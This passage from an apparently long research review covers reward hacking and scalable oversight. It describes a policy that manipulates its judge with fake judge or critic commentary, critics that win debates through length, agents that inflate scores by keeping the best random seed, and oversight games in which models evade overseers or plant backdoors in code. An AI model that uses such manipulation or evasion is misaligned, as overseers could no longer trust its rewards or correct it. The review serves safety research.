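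*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied a policy that becomes better than its judge at competition mathematics during training. The policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The judge solved 67% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

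In ordinary training, the policy wrote a solution and the reward was the share of eight independent verdicts that accepted it. The reward kept rising, but the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The judge's verdicts also became less accurate. Unlike the policies in Wang's experiment, this one learned to manipulate its judge openly. By 60% of the way through, almost all its solutions contained commentary written as if it came from the judge or a critic.

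Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, the same model with a different prompt, which wrote a short critique of each solution before the judge decided. If the solution earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r, so the critic gained by convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Under this debate training, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's performance stayed near its peak instead of declining.

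| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Staying near the peak probably matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

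Some of the delay in exploitation may be due to slower training. For stability, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and half of each batch went to training the critic. Slower training would explain a later decline more easily than a higher peak.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge faster. A critique helped, and adding a rebuttal from the solver helped more, bringing accuracy close to that of the stronger judge with a critique alone. Early experiments with the stronger judge had shown no benefit from a rebuttal.

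The paper describes reward hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the policy, but this experiment doesn't test that. Weakening the judge lowers its quality and also widens the gap between it and the policy, and either change could speed up exploitation. No run used a language-model judge more capable than the policy.

Debate is promising if the gap matters, because the critic improves along with the policy. But the judge still has to use what the critic knows. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions accurately when they trained it on correct labels, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict.

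The critic can also exploit the judge. Without a word limit, critics soon won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge favored. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues also had the judge compare two solutions, as in most preference training, and the policy exploited these comparisons faster than it exploited verdicts on single solutions.

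### Two ratings for each model

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* measures the effects of overseer and policy separately. The researchers had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an evader. Each model played both roles and received an Elo rating for each. The probability that the overseer wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

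They then related both ratings to the model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. Their curve has three pieces. Below an ability of g₁, a model can't play at all and its rating in the game is flat. Between g₁ and g₂, the rating rises linearly. Above g₂, the model has mastered the game and further ability doesn't raise its rating. Tic-tac-toe is an extreme case of this limit, since perfect players always draw. A simple counting game showed all three pieces. For the oversight games, the researchers used only as many pieces as the data supported.

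The straight middle piece leads back to the formula at the start of this section. If an overseer's rating rises by a points for each point of general ability and an evader's rises by b points, the evader's lead is

constant − a × (overseer's ability) + b × (evader's ability)

The measured slopes varied widely between games. The last column gives the overseer's estimated success rate against an evader 400 points above it in general ability.

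| Game | Overseer's slope | Evader's slope | Overseer's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate: pick the correct side | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia: identify the hidden opponent | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code: spot a planted flaw | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargame: contain an AI in a simulated story | Rises | Flat | 9.4% |

In debate and the wargame, the outcome depended on the overseer's ability and hardly at all on the evader's, so b was close to zero. In Mafia both mattered, but the overseer's mattered more. In backdoor code the evader's ability mattered more (b was larger than a), which means overseers would fall behind even if both sides improved equally. So neither view is right for every task.

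The slope in backdoor code is steep because abler models were better at programming, and so more likely to produce code with a working flaw. Once they had done so, overseers caught them about as often as they caught weaker models, so the slope isn't evidence that abler models hid flaws better. Debate's success rate of 51.7% is much higher than the others, but barely above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing.

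The estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations that assume the straight lines continue. The 14 models in the study spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so no overseer faced an evader 400 points above it. The study also prompted models to evade oversight rather than training them against a particular overseer, and reinforcement learning might give a steeper slope than prompting.

### Chains of overseers

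The success rates in the table already assume the best use of a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each step has a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates at each step.

Suppose both slopes are 1, an overseer leads an evader of equal general ability by 600 points, and the final evader is 800 points higher in general ability than the first overseer.

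| Steps in the chain | Ability gap at each step | Success at each step | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 400 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 200 | 91% | 68% |
| 8 | 100 | 95% | 65% |

Four steps are best here, because any more would add more risk of failure than they remove. Without the 600-point head start, a single step is best, but it succeeds only 1% of the time. The researchers proved that, when the slopes are equal, splitting the gap into several steps helps only if overseers have an advantage at equal ability.

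The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that each overseen model can be trusted to oversee the next. If one model passed a blind spot on to its successor, failures would be correlated and the product would be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared blind spots in related reward models.

### Training a strong judge on weak labels

A developer can also make the judge as large as the policy by building both on the same pretrained network. The labels may then be the weak point if they come from people or models less capable than the network trained on them.

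Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much this matters. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. They measured the share of the performance gap that the weak labels recovered:

share recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

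The "ceiling" is the performance of the larger model trained on correct labels. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 65% and the ceiling is 80%, the share of the gap recovered is 0.25. A student that only copied its supervisor would have a share of 0.

When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the share was typically about half on standard language tasks. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised it to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for reward modeling. On comparisons from OpenAI's ChatGPT data, students did better than their supervisors but stayed far below the ceiling, even with the best method, which first trained the student further on text from the task without preference labels.

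A weak model consistently mislabels particular kinds of examples, so a student trained on its labels can learn the errors as if they were part of the task.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a bound for regression problems, where the model predicts a number:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student's predictions differ from the weak labels by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The student improves to the extent that it doesn't copy its supervisor's mistakes. If it is flexible enough to reproduce every weak label, the difference is zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. A larger network may have learned more about the task, but it may also be better at copying errors.

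More recently, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic worked on the same problem with open models in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion to predict preferences between chat answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on it for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

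The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on those labels, which a developer with only weak labels couldn't do. Some of the 97% may therefore come from picking methods that happened to score well. The agents also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem, such as trying many random seeds and keeping the best.

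The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The researchers then adapted another of the top methods to preference data for Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They think the starting model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels, and that a better way of eliciting those preferences might have helped.

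Both teams measured accuracy on fixed test sets and didn't train a policy against the resulting reward models, so it is unclear how accurate those models would remain as a policy's answers changed. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) addresses part of this problem by testing weakly supervised reward models on preferences that differ from those in their training data.

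## How policies and world models scale

How fast judges need to improve depends on how fast policies improve. A language-model policy gets its skill from pretraining, which makes it a world model in the broad sense, and from reinforcement learning. Researchers have fitted scaling laws to both stages, but the two sets of laws use different units.

### Predicting text

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted three power laws to the loss on new text, in nats per token:

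L ∝ N^−0.076

L ∝ D^−0.095

L ∝ C^−0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute. The first two laws apply when nothing else limits the loss, and the third assumes the best division of compute between model size and data. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters, 1,500 times as much data, or a million times as much compute.

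The improvement carried over to other kinds of text. On books or Wikipedia, the loss fell as the models grew, staying above the loss on the training distribution by a roughly constant amount. Preference models may not improve on every kind of test. WorldPM's loss kept falling on some test sets but stayed flat on the subjective ones.

These laws have no floor, although Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss must level off before it reaches zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) added one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

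L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the three terms. The first is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second comes from the limited size of the network, and the third from training it on a finite sample.

The new exponents are several times larger than the old ones, but most of the difference comes from the floor. The table applies the formula to two models. The second has ten times the parameters and ten times the data, so training it takes 100 times as much compute.

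| Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 0.89 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 0.44 |

The total loss falls by 17%, an exponent of −0.04 in compute, close to the −0.050 of Kaplan and colleagues. The part of the loss above the floor halves, an exponent of −0.15. Anyone comparing a language model's exponent with a reward model's therefore has to check whether both fits include a floor.

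The two teams disagreed about how to divide additional compute between network size and data. With 100 times as much compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the network 29 times larger and used 3.5 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both tenfold. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of the disagreement to the Kaplan team's decision not to count embedding parameters, which convert tokens into vectors.

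Researchers have not settled why the loss follows a power law. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) splits the loss into components and finds that only one, which depends on how highly the model ranks the correct token, falls as a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats scaling laws as local descriptions because their slopes differ between training regimes.

### Predicting environments

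Pearce and colleagues studied world models in the narrow sense, using 8.6 years of recorded human play from *Bleeding Edge*, a multiplayer combat game. They trained world models to predict the next image from earlier images and controller actions, and policies to predict the player's next action, a method of imitating people called behavior cloning. Because both learned from the same recordings, the comparison is unusually direct.

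Their main exponents describe how the best model size grows with compute, not how the loss changes. An exponent of 0.5 means the network and the dataset should grow at the same rate, and a higher one means the network should grow faster. They preferred to estimate these exponents by fitting a line through the best model at each compute budget. Their fallback was to fit a loss formula like Hoffmann and colleagues' to all the training curves.

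| Model | Input per image | Exponent, best models | Exponent, loss formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 256 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| World model | 540 tokens | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Imitation policy | 540 tokens | n/a | 0.32 |
| Imitation policy | One vector | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The world model with 256 tokens per image scales almost exactly as Hoffmann and colleagues found for text. To test this scaling law, Pearce and colleagues trained an 894-million-parameter model with ten times the compute used for the fit, and its loss, size and data agreed well with the prediction. They found similar laws on two weeks of recordings from a robot arm.

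With the same network design and 540 tokens per image, the imitation policy needed a much smaller network and more data. At 10^19 operations, the best imitation policy had 11 million parameters and the best world model had 110 million. At a tenth of that compute, the sizes were 2 million and 27 million. (The growth from 2 to 11 million implies an exponent nearer 0.7 than 0.32, so the experiment doesn't pin down the imitation exponent very well.)

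The paper gives two reasons for the difference. About 97% of the tokens in the recordings are image tokens, which the world model has to predict, and only 3% are action tokens. Actions are also a coarser target, because the recorded action is the same whether a player walks straight ahead to chase an enemy, to escape one or to reach a checkpoint.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained small networks to predict the next character in Shakespeare. They then scored only the last of every 16 characters and merged all possible characters into two random classes. The exponent for the best model size fell from 0.63 to 0.15. In the game, the same fitting method gives a similar drop, from 0.78 to 0.32.

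A preference label is even sparser and coarser. A pair of 500-token answers gives a reward model one target with two possible values, while a language model gets about 1,000 targets from the same text, each with tens of thousands of possible values. By analogy, reward models should benefit more from extra data than from extra parameters. The evidence is mixed. Doubling the data helped more than doubling the model size in Bai and colleagues' formula, but Stiennon and colleagues had found the opposite. The analogy is also loose, because reward models start from pretrained networks, while Pearce and colleagues trained their models from scratch.

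The exponents also depend on how the data is encoded. In a small experiment on books, the exponent for the best model size was 0.66 with single-character tokens and 0.44 with GPT-2's tokens, which are mostly whole words or large pieces of them. So an exponent describes a particular set-up more than games or language in general.

Some agents learn to predict both the environment and the reward. The best known are the Dreamer agents, which train a policy on their own predictions. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues varied the model from 12 million to 400 million parameters, and larger models reached higher scores with less experience. They also blocked one training signal at a time from shaping the network's internal representation. Blocking the signal that came from reconstructing observations hurt performance much more than blocking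 the signals that came from predicting rewards and future returns.

Dreamer therefore learns most of what it needs by predicting its observations. Reward prediction could still limit the policy, because a reward predictor can be poor even when it uses a good representation. The environment also supplies the reward targets at every step, so Dreamer's results provide little evidence about rewards that somebody has to label.

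### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

Scores in reinforcement learning rarely follow power laws. For example, an agent may score nothing until it learns to jump a gap, then improve quickly. *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) therefore converts each score into "intrinsic performance", the smallest amount of training compute with which an agent of any size can reach that score. If an agent of the best size needs 10 units of compute to score 50, every agent that scores 50 has an intrinsic performance of 10.

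Intrinsic performance followed power laws in network size and in the amount of interaction with the environment. Its exponent against compute is 1 by definition when the agent is the best size, so that exponent doesn't measure how fast reinforcement learning improves anything. Converting performance into compute is still useful here, because it would work equally well for a reward model's accuracy and would put reward models and policies in the same unit.

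For language models, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate on held-out problems, R₀ is its starting value and A is its ceiling. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain. B sets how steep the curve is.

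Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1. The pass rate is then 24% at a tenth of C_mid, 40% at C_mid, 56% at ten times C_mid and 59.6% at a hundred times. Well below C_mid, the gain over R₀ grows approximately as a power law, C^B, and well above it, the distance to the ceiling shrinks approximately as C^−B.

The project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems. The researchers measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 training steps and fitted a curve to the results. Leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours made the fits more stable. For the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

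Training recipes differed in their ceilings, and the researchers' own recipe, ScaleRL, had the highest, at 0.61. Calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision alone raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and the choice of loss function also had a large effect. Other choices, such as the order of the problems or how rewards are normalized, mainly changed how quickly the policy approached its ceiling. Some recipes that looked better at small budgets were worse at large ones, so a short trial can be misleading unless somebody fits the whole curve.

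The ceiling also depends on the size of the pretrained model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that a larger model that uses 17 billion parameters at a time matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Scaling up pretraining therefore also makes each GPU-hour of reinforcement learning more productive.

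Several newer studies replace the curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the budgets of most researchers, and compares the two laws:

R = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref)

Here b is the slope and C_ref is a reference amount of compute. Both laws fitted the data with an average R² above 0.99. Their predictions were reliable up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics, and varied more in programming and planning.

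Doubling compute is too small a change to distinguish the two laws. In the example above, a line that touches the curve at C_mid predicts a pass rate of 46.9% at twice that compute, and the curve predicts 46.7%. The line reaches 60% at 7.4 times C_mid, where the curve is still at 55%, and the line eventually passes 100%, which is impossible. All these predictions cover a short range compared with the text laws, which span up to eight orders of magnitude. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of two for their smaller model and just under three for the larger one.

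Developers have been increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning quickly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

The law comes from training on problems with checkable answers, so the policies optimized something close to the gold reward, and the curve never turns down. If a learned reward model replaced the answer key, the proxy reward might follow the same curve while the gold reward fell.

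### Why a lower loss is not a better policy

World models and policies have different objectives, even when the same network serves as both. A model trained to predict the moves of average chess players should assign the right probability to their blunders, while a policy should avoid playing them. A network can therefore become a much better player without becoming a better predictor.

The difference has become a practical question, because Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress for AI developers. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published this measure for 13 of the company's models. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two contain the same information.)

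Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these numbers. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI didn't publish the compute, so this is a trend over time, not a scaling law. The test data was a small sample of the company's own code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden bend is a measurement artifact, though the blog's author doubts it.

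The early part of the trend is slow. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. According to the blog, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered with Anthropic's own loss curve and a list of the drawbacks of loss. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The table shows four OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal's (2026) account of Kaplan's post.

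| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but scores only 10 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Kaplan interprets this to mean that a low loss sets a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum.

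Anthropic's losses can't be directly compared with OpenAI's, because each company uses its own test data and units. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), avoided this problem by measuring the losses of 19 open reasoning models on the same new texts. The models had 8 billion to a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov then predicted each model's capability score from its loss and release date.

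At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so the loss doesn't account for about half of that improvement. The result was about the same with losses on code, web pages or other text, so OpenAI's choice of code seems less important. But the release date reflects everything that changed over those 18 months, so the 6.9 points include the effects of more than reinforcement learning. The estimate also comes from open models, and Ivanov is unsure whether the leading companies' models behave the same way.

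The pretrained network that a policy and a reward model share is a poor guide to how the two compare. Both can start from the same loss, but the policy then gains a great deal from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the reward model may not gain as much from its own training.

### Producing and judging inside one model

One way to compare the two skills is to have a single model do both. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had language models write several answers to each question, score those answers themselves, and give more weight to the ones with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement:

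gap = accuracy after selection − accuracy before selection

A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, so the researchers also used a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the share of answers that were initially wrong. This relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

The relative gap can grow without any improvement in judging, so its growth doesn't show that judging improves faster than producing. The first two rows below describe hypothetical models that judge equally well, accepting the same shares of right and wrong answers. The third describes a strong solver that misses more of its own mistakes.

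| Accuracy before selection | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after selection | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 50% | 73% | 13 points | 32% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 94% | 4 points | 42% |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | 92% | 2 points | 20% |

Between the first and second rows, the gap shrinks and the relative gap grows only because the second model solves more problems. The case in the third row is a more realistic concern, because the judges in Wang's experiment were worse at telling the larger policy's right answers from its wrong ones. The trend that Song and colleagues measured is evidence against a steep decline in judging, which would have lowered the relative gap, but it can't show that judging keeps up.

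Their method also needs answers that somebody can check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge research proposals without an answer key. They asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety research proposals was better, had them discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, and kept only labels given with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced human would agree on 77%.

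With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, which would score at least that high about 4% of the time. The gap between 60% and the human estimate is more than three standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable used very few tokens and had no web search. Longer reasoning might raise both the model's score and the human one. Nobody knows whether the proposals the researchers preferred would have led to better research.

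In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November and found that newer models did no better, with two near chance and one below it. The sample is too small to show that the models got worse at judging research. But they are much better than their predecessors at programming and mathematics, and a comparable improvement in judging research should have been visible.

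TASTE doesn't measure how well the same models write proposals, so it can't be used to measure a generation-verification gap. The nearest evidence on producing research comes from the Claude agents that improved weak-to-strong training, but they had access to scores, so they didn't need good judgment to know which ideas worked.

### The laws side by side

The text and reward-model losses have similar exponents. Ten times as much compute lowers the text loss by 11% and the loss in Dou and colleagues' first training stage by 8%, and neither fit includes a minimum loss above zero. But that stage involves no human preferences, and the best available laws for accuracy on human preferences and for gold reward are logarithmic or slower.

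| Source | Quantity, and what increases | Range | Exponent or form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Text loss, parameters | 768 to 1.5 billion | −0.076 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Text loss, tokens | 22 million to 23 billion | −0.095 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Text loss, compute | Eight orders of magnitude | −0.050 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Text loss above the floor, parameters | 70 million to 16 billion | −0.34 |
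| Hoffmann and colleagues | Text loss above the floor, tokens | 5 billion to 500 billion | −0.28 |
| Pearce and colleagues | Best size of a game world model, compute | With 256 tokens, checked at 10 times the fitted compute | 0.49 (256 tokens per image), 0.62 (540 tokens) |
| Pearce and colleagues | Best size of an imitation policy, compute | Fitted range only | 0.32 (540 tokens per image), 0.66 (one vector) |
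| Hilton and colleagues | Intrinsic performance, compute | Agents of the best size | 1 by definition |
| Khatri and colleagues | Pass rate in mathematics, reinforcement learning compute | 1,500 to 100,000 GPU-hours | Levels off; steepness B varies by recipe |
| *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* | Pass rate, reinforcement learning compute | Reliable to twice the fitted compute in mathematics | Logarithmic |
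| Dou and colleagues | Loss at telling policies apart, parameters | 50 million to 1 billion | −0.0425 |
| Dou and colleagues | Loss at telling policies apart, compute | Up to 54 billion tokens | −0.0342 |
| Bai and colleagues | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons, parameters and comparisons | Up to 52 billion parameters | Logarithmic; about 0.5 points per doubling of size, 1.0 per doubling of data |
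| Gao and colleagues | Best-of-n coefficients α and β, reward-model parameters | 3 million to 3 billion | Roughly linear in the logarithm |
| Aouad and colleagues | Highest gold reward, comparisons | 600 to 300,000 | Square root of the logarithm |

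## What the relative growth rates imply for future overoptimization

The scaling laws suggest an argument that overoptimization will get worse. It has three premises:

1. As developers use more compute, they put more optimization pressure on reward models.
2. The pressure that a reward model can withstand rises more slowly.
3. Developers don't add enough preference data or reward-model size to make up the difference.

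If all of this is true, training will carry policies further past the point where the gold reward peaks. A developer could prevent that by stopping earlier, but then the extra compute would bring no improvement. The peak is also hard to find without a gold reward to measure.

### Does more compute mean more pressure?

As the previous section described, developers are spending more on reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on it for the larger of its two models, which has about a trillion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts at 1,568 tasks. The model's score on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, rose steadily from 58.4 to 72.6 as spending increased, which gives Xiaomi a reason to keep spending.

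The best share of compute for reinforcement learning may also depend on the total budget. Using a simplified mathematical model, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that the best share first rises and then falls as the budget grows. But compute for reinforcement learning can still grow while its share falls. If the share drops from 30% to 20% while the budget grows tenfold, compute for reinforcement learning grows to about 6.7 times its original amount.

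Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that there is little public data on this. It also argues that reinforcement learning has probably become much more compute-efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3. If so, compute figures understate how much developers have increased optimization.

A better objection is that more compute doesn't necessarily mean more pressure on the reward model. A larger policy uses more compute per token, so with the same budget it makes fewer attempts and gets fewer weight updates, as *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes. A developer who uses ten times the compute to train a policy ten times the size may not train it for any more steps. The pressure would then grow only if larger policies exploited a fixed reward model more at each step, and the evidence for that is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward peaked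 at almost the same KL divergence for two policy sizes. Raychev and colleagues found that, with a reasoning judge, larger policies peaked after fewer steps.

Much of the new compute also goes to tasks that don't need a learned reward model. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on reinforcement learning that teaches models to complete tasks. Scale AI is describing its own business, but Xiaomi's choice of tasks is consistent with this account. In Xiaomi's cybersecurity tasks, for example, an agent must write an input that triggers a known bug, and a simple rule accepts the input only if the type and location of the crash match the record. More training on such tasks does not further optimize against a model of human preferences.

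The total amount of optimization is almost certainly rising, but the pressure on learned reward models is probably growing more slowly than spending on reinforcement learning.

### Does resistance grow more slowly?

The case that reward models improve slowly rests on the scaling laws for accuracy and data. Doubling the size of a reward model or its dataset adds one or two percentage points of accuracy, and the gold reward attainable with a dataset grows with the square root of the logarithm of the dataset's size.

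These laws don't account for the improvement from starting with a better pretrained network, which requires very little from the reward model's developer. The choice of network alone made a 6.5-point difference between two Skywork reward models of the same size.

The gold reward also peaks later with larger reward models, and this effect is surprisingly strong under the law that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning. A coefficient β controls how soon the gold reward falls, and it shrinks by a roughly fixed amount each time the reward model doubles in size. Suppose α, the other coefficient, is 0.6, β starts at 0.20, and each doubling lowers β by 0.01. The first doubling moves the peak from 55 nats of KL divergence to 75, an increase of 37%. The eleventh, which lowers β from 0.10 to 0.09, almost quadruples the KL divergence at the peak. If pressure means KL divergence, resistance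 in this example eventually grows faster than reward-model size, contrary to the premise that it grows more slowly.

The experiment covered only about ten doublings, so the example mainly shows how much the forecast depends on which law one extends. The law for reward-model size predicts that overoptimization disappears once β reaches zero, while the law for data predicts that each further gain takes many times more comparisons than the last. The first law comes from an experiment that held the data fixed, and the second from one that held the model fixed. The premise is therefore much better supported for a developer who only collects more comparisons than for one who also uses larger reward models.

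### How many comparisons more optimization would need

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* recommends, as described earlier, that the KL budget K grow in step with ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the overlap between the answers to different prompts. With a smaller budget, the developer misses out on possible gains, and with a larger one, the policy risks overoptimizing. Solving for M gives the data that a budget requires:

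M ≈ e^K / p

For best-of-n with many draws, K is about ln n − 1, so M is about 0.37·n/p and grows linearly with n. Under the paper's more cautious limit, ln(p√(2M)), M grows with n². Linear growth is manageable because the compute needed to draw and score answers also grows linearly with n.

Reinforcement learning looks far worse. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If K = c·t², the formula becomes

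M ≈ e^(c·t²) / p

Suppose a policy reaches a KL divergence of 5 nats after 100 steps, and 10,000 comparisons are just enough to support that much divergence. The third column applies the formula directly. The last column assumes that only a tenth of the KL divergence comes from choosing answers with higher rewards.

| Steps | KL (nats) | Comparisons needed if all the KL counts | Comparisons needed if a tenth counts |
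|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 150 | 11 | 5.2 million | 19,000 |
| 200 | 20 | 33 billion | 45,000 |
| 300 | 45 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 546,000 |

At $1.30 each, 33 billion human comparisons would cost $43 billion. In the last column, the same doubling of training steps requires 4.5 times as many comparisons, which many developers could afford.

The huge numbers are doubtful because optimizers differ in how much they gain from the same KL. The theorem behind the formula bounds what the best possible policy can gain with K nats. Best-of-n comes close to that bound, but reinforcement learning needs far more KL for the same gain. Nobody knows whether the useful share of reinforcement learning's KL is a tenth, or whether it stays constant during training. If the share is constant, the requirement still grows exponentially with the square of the number of steps, but is much lower.

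The KL doesn't always grow quadratically, either. With a KL penalty, the policy approaches a point where further reward no longer outweighs the added penalty, and the KL stops growing. PPO, the algorithm in these experiments, also discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy. Gao and colleagues say that this makes the KL grow much more slowly, and that it seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons they don't understand.

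The formula has also never been tested on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The paper leaves that to future work, along with human preferences and comparisons chosen during training.

A safer calculation leaves out KL and uses the same theorem's limit on gold reward, which depends only on the amount of data, whatever the optimizer. Raising the gain from 2 to 3 standard deviations multiplies the minimum number of comparisons by 14, and going from 3 to 4 multiplies it by another 33. The calculation still relies on the simplified model, with normally distributed rewards and pairs chosen in advance, but it supports the premise about data without depending on how reinforcement learning uses KL.

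### Do developers compensate?

Developers can collect fresh comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model. This helps, but later rounds add less than earlier ones, both in theory and for most methods in the experiment by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi. Each round also requires paying for new labels.

Recent accounts from developers describe several other ways to strengthen the judge.

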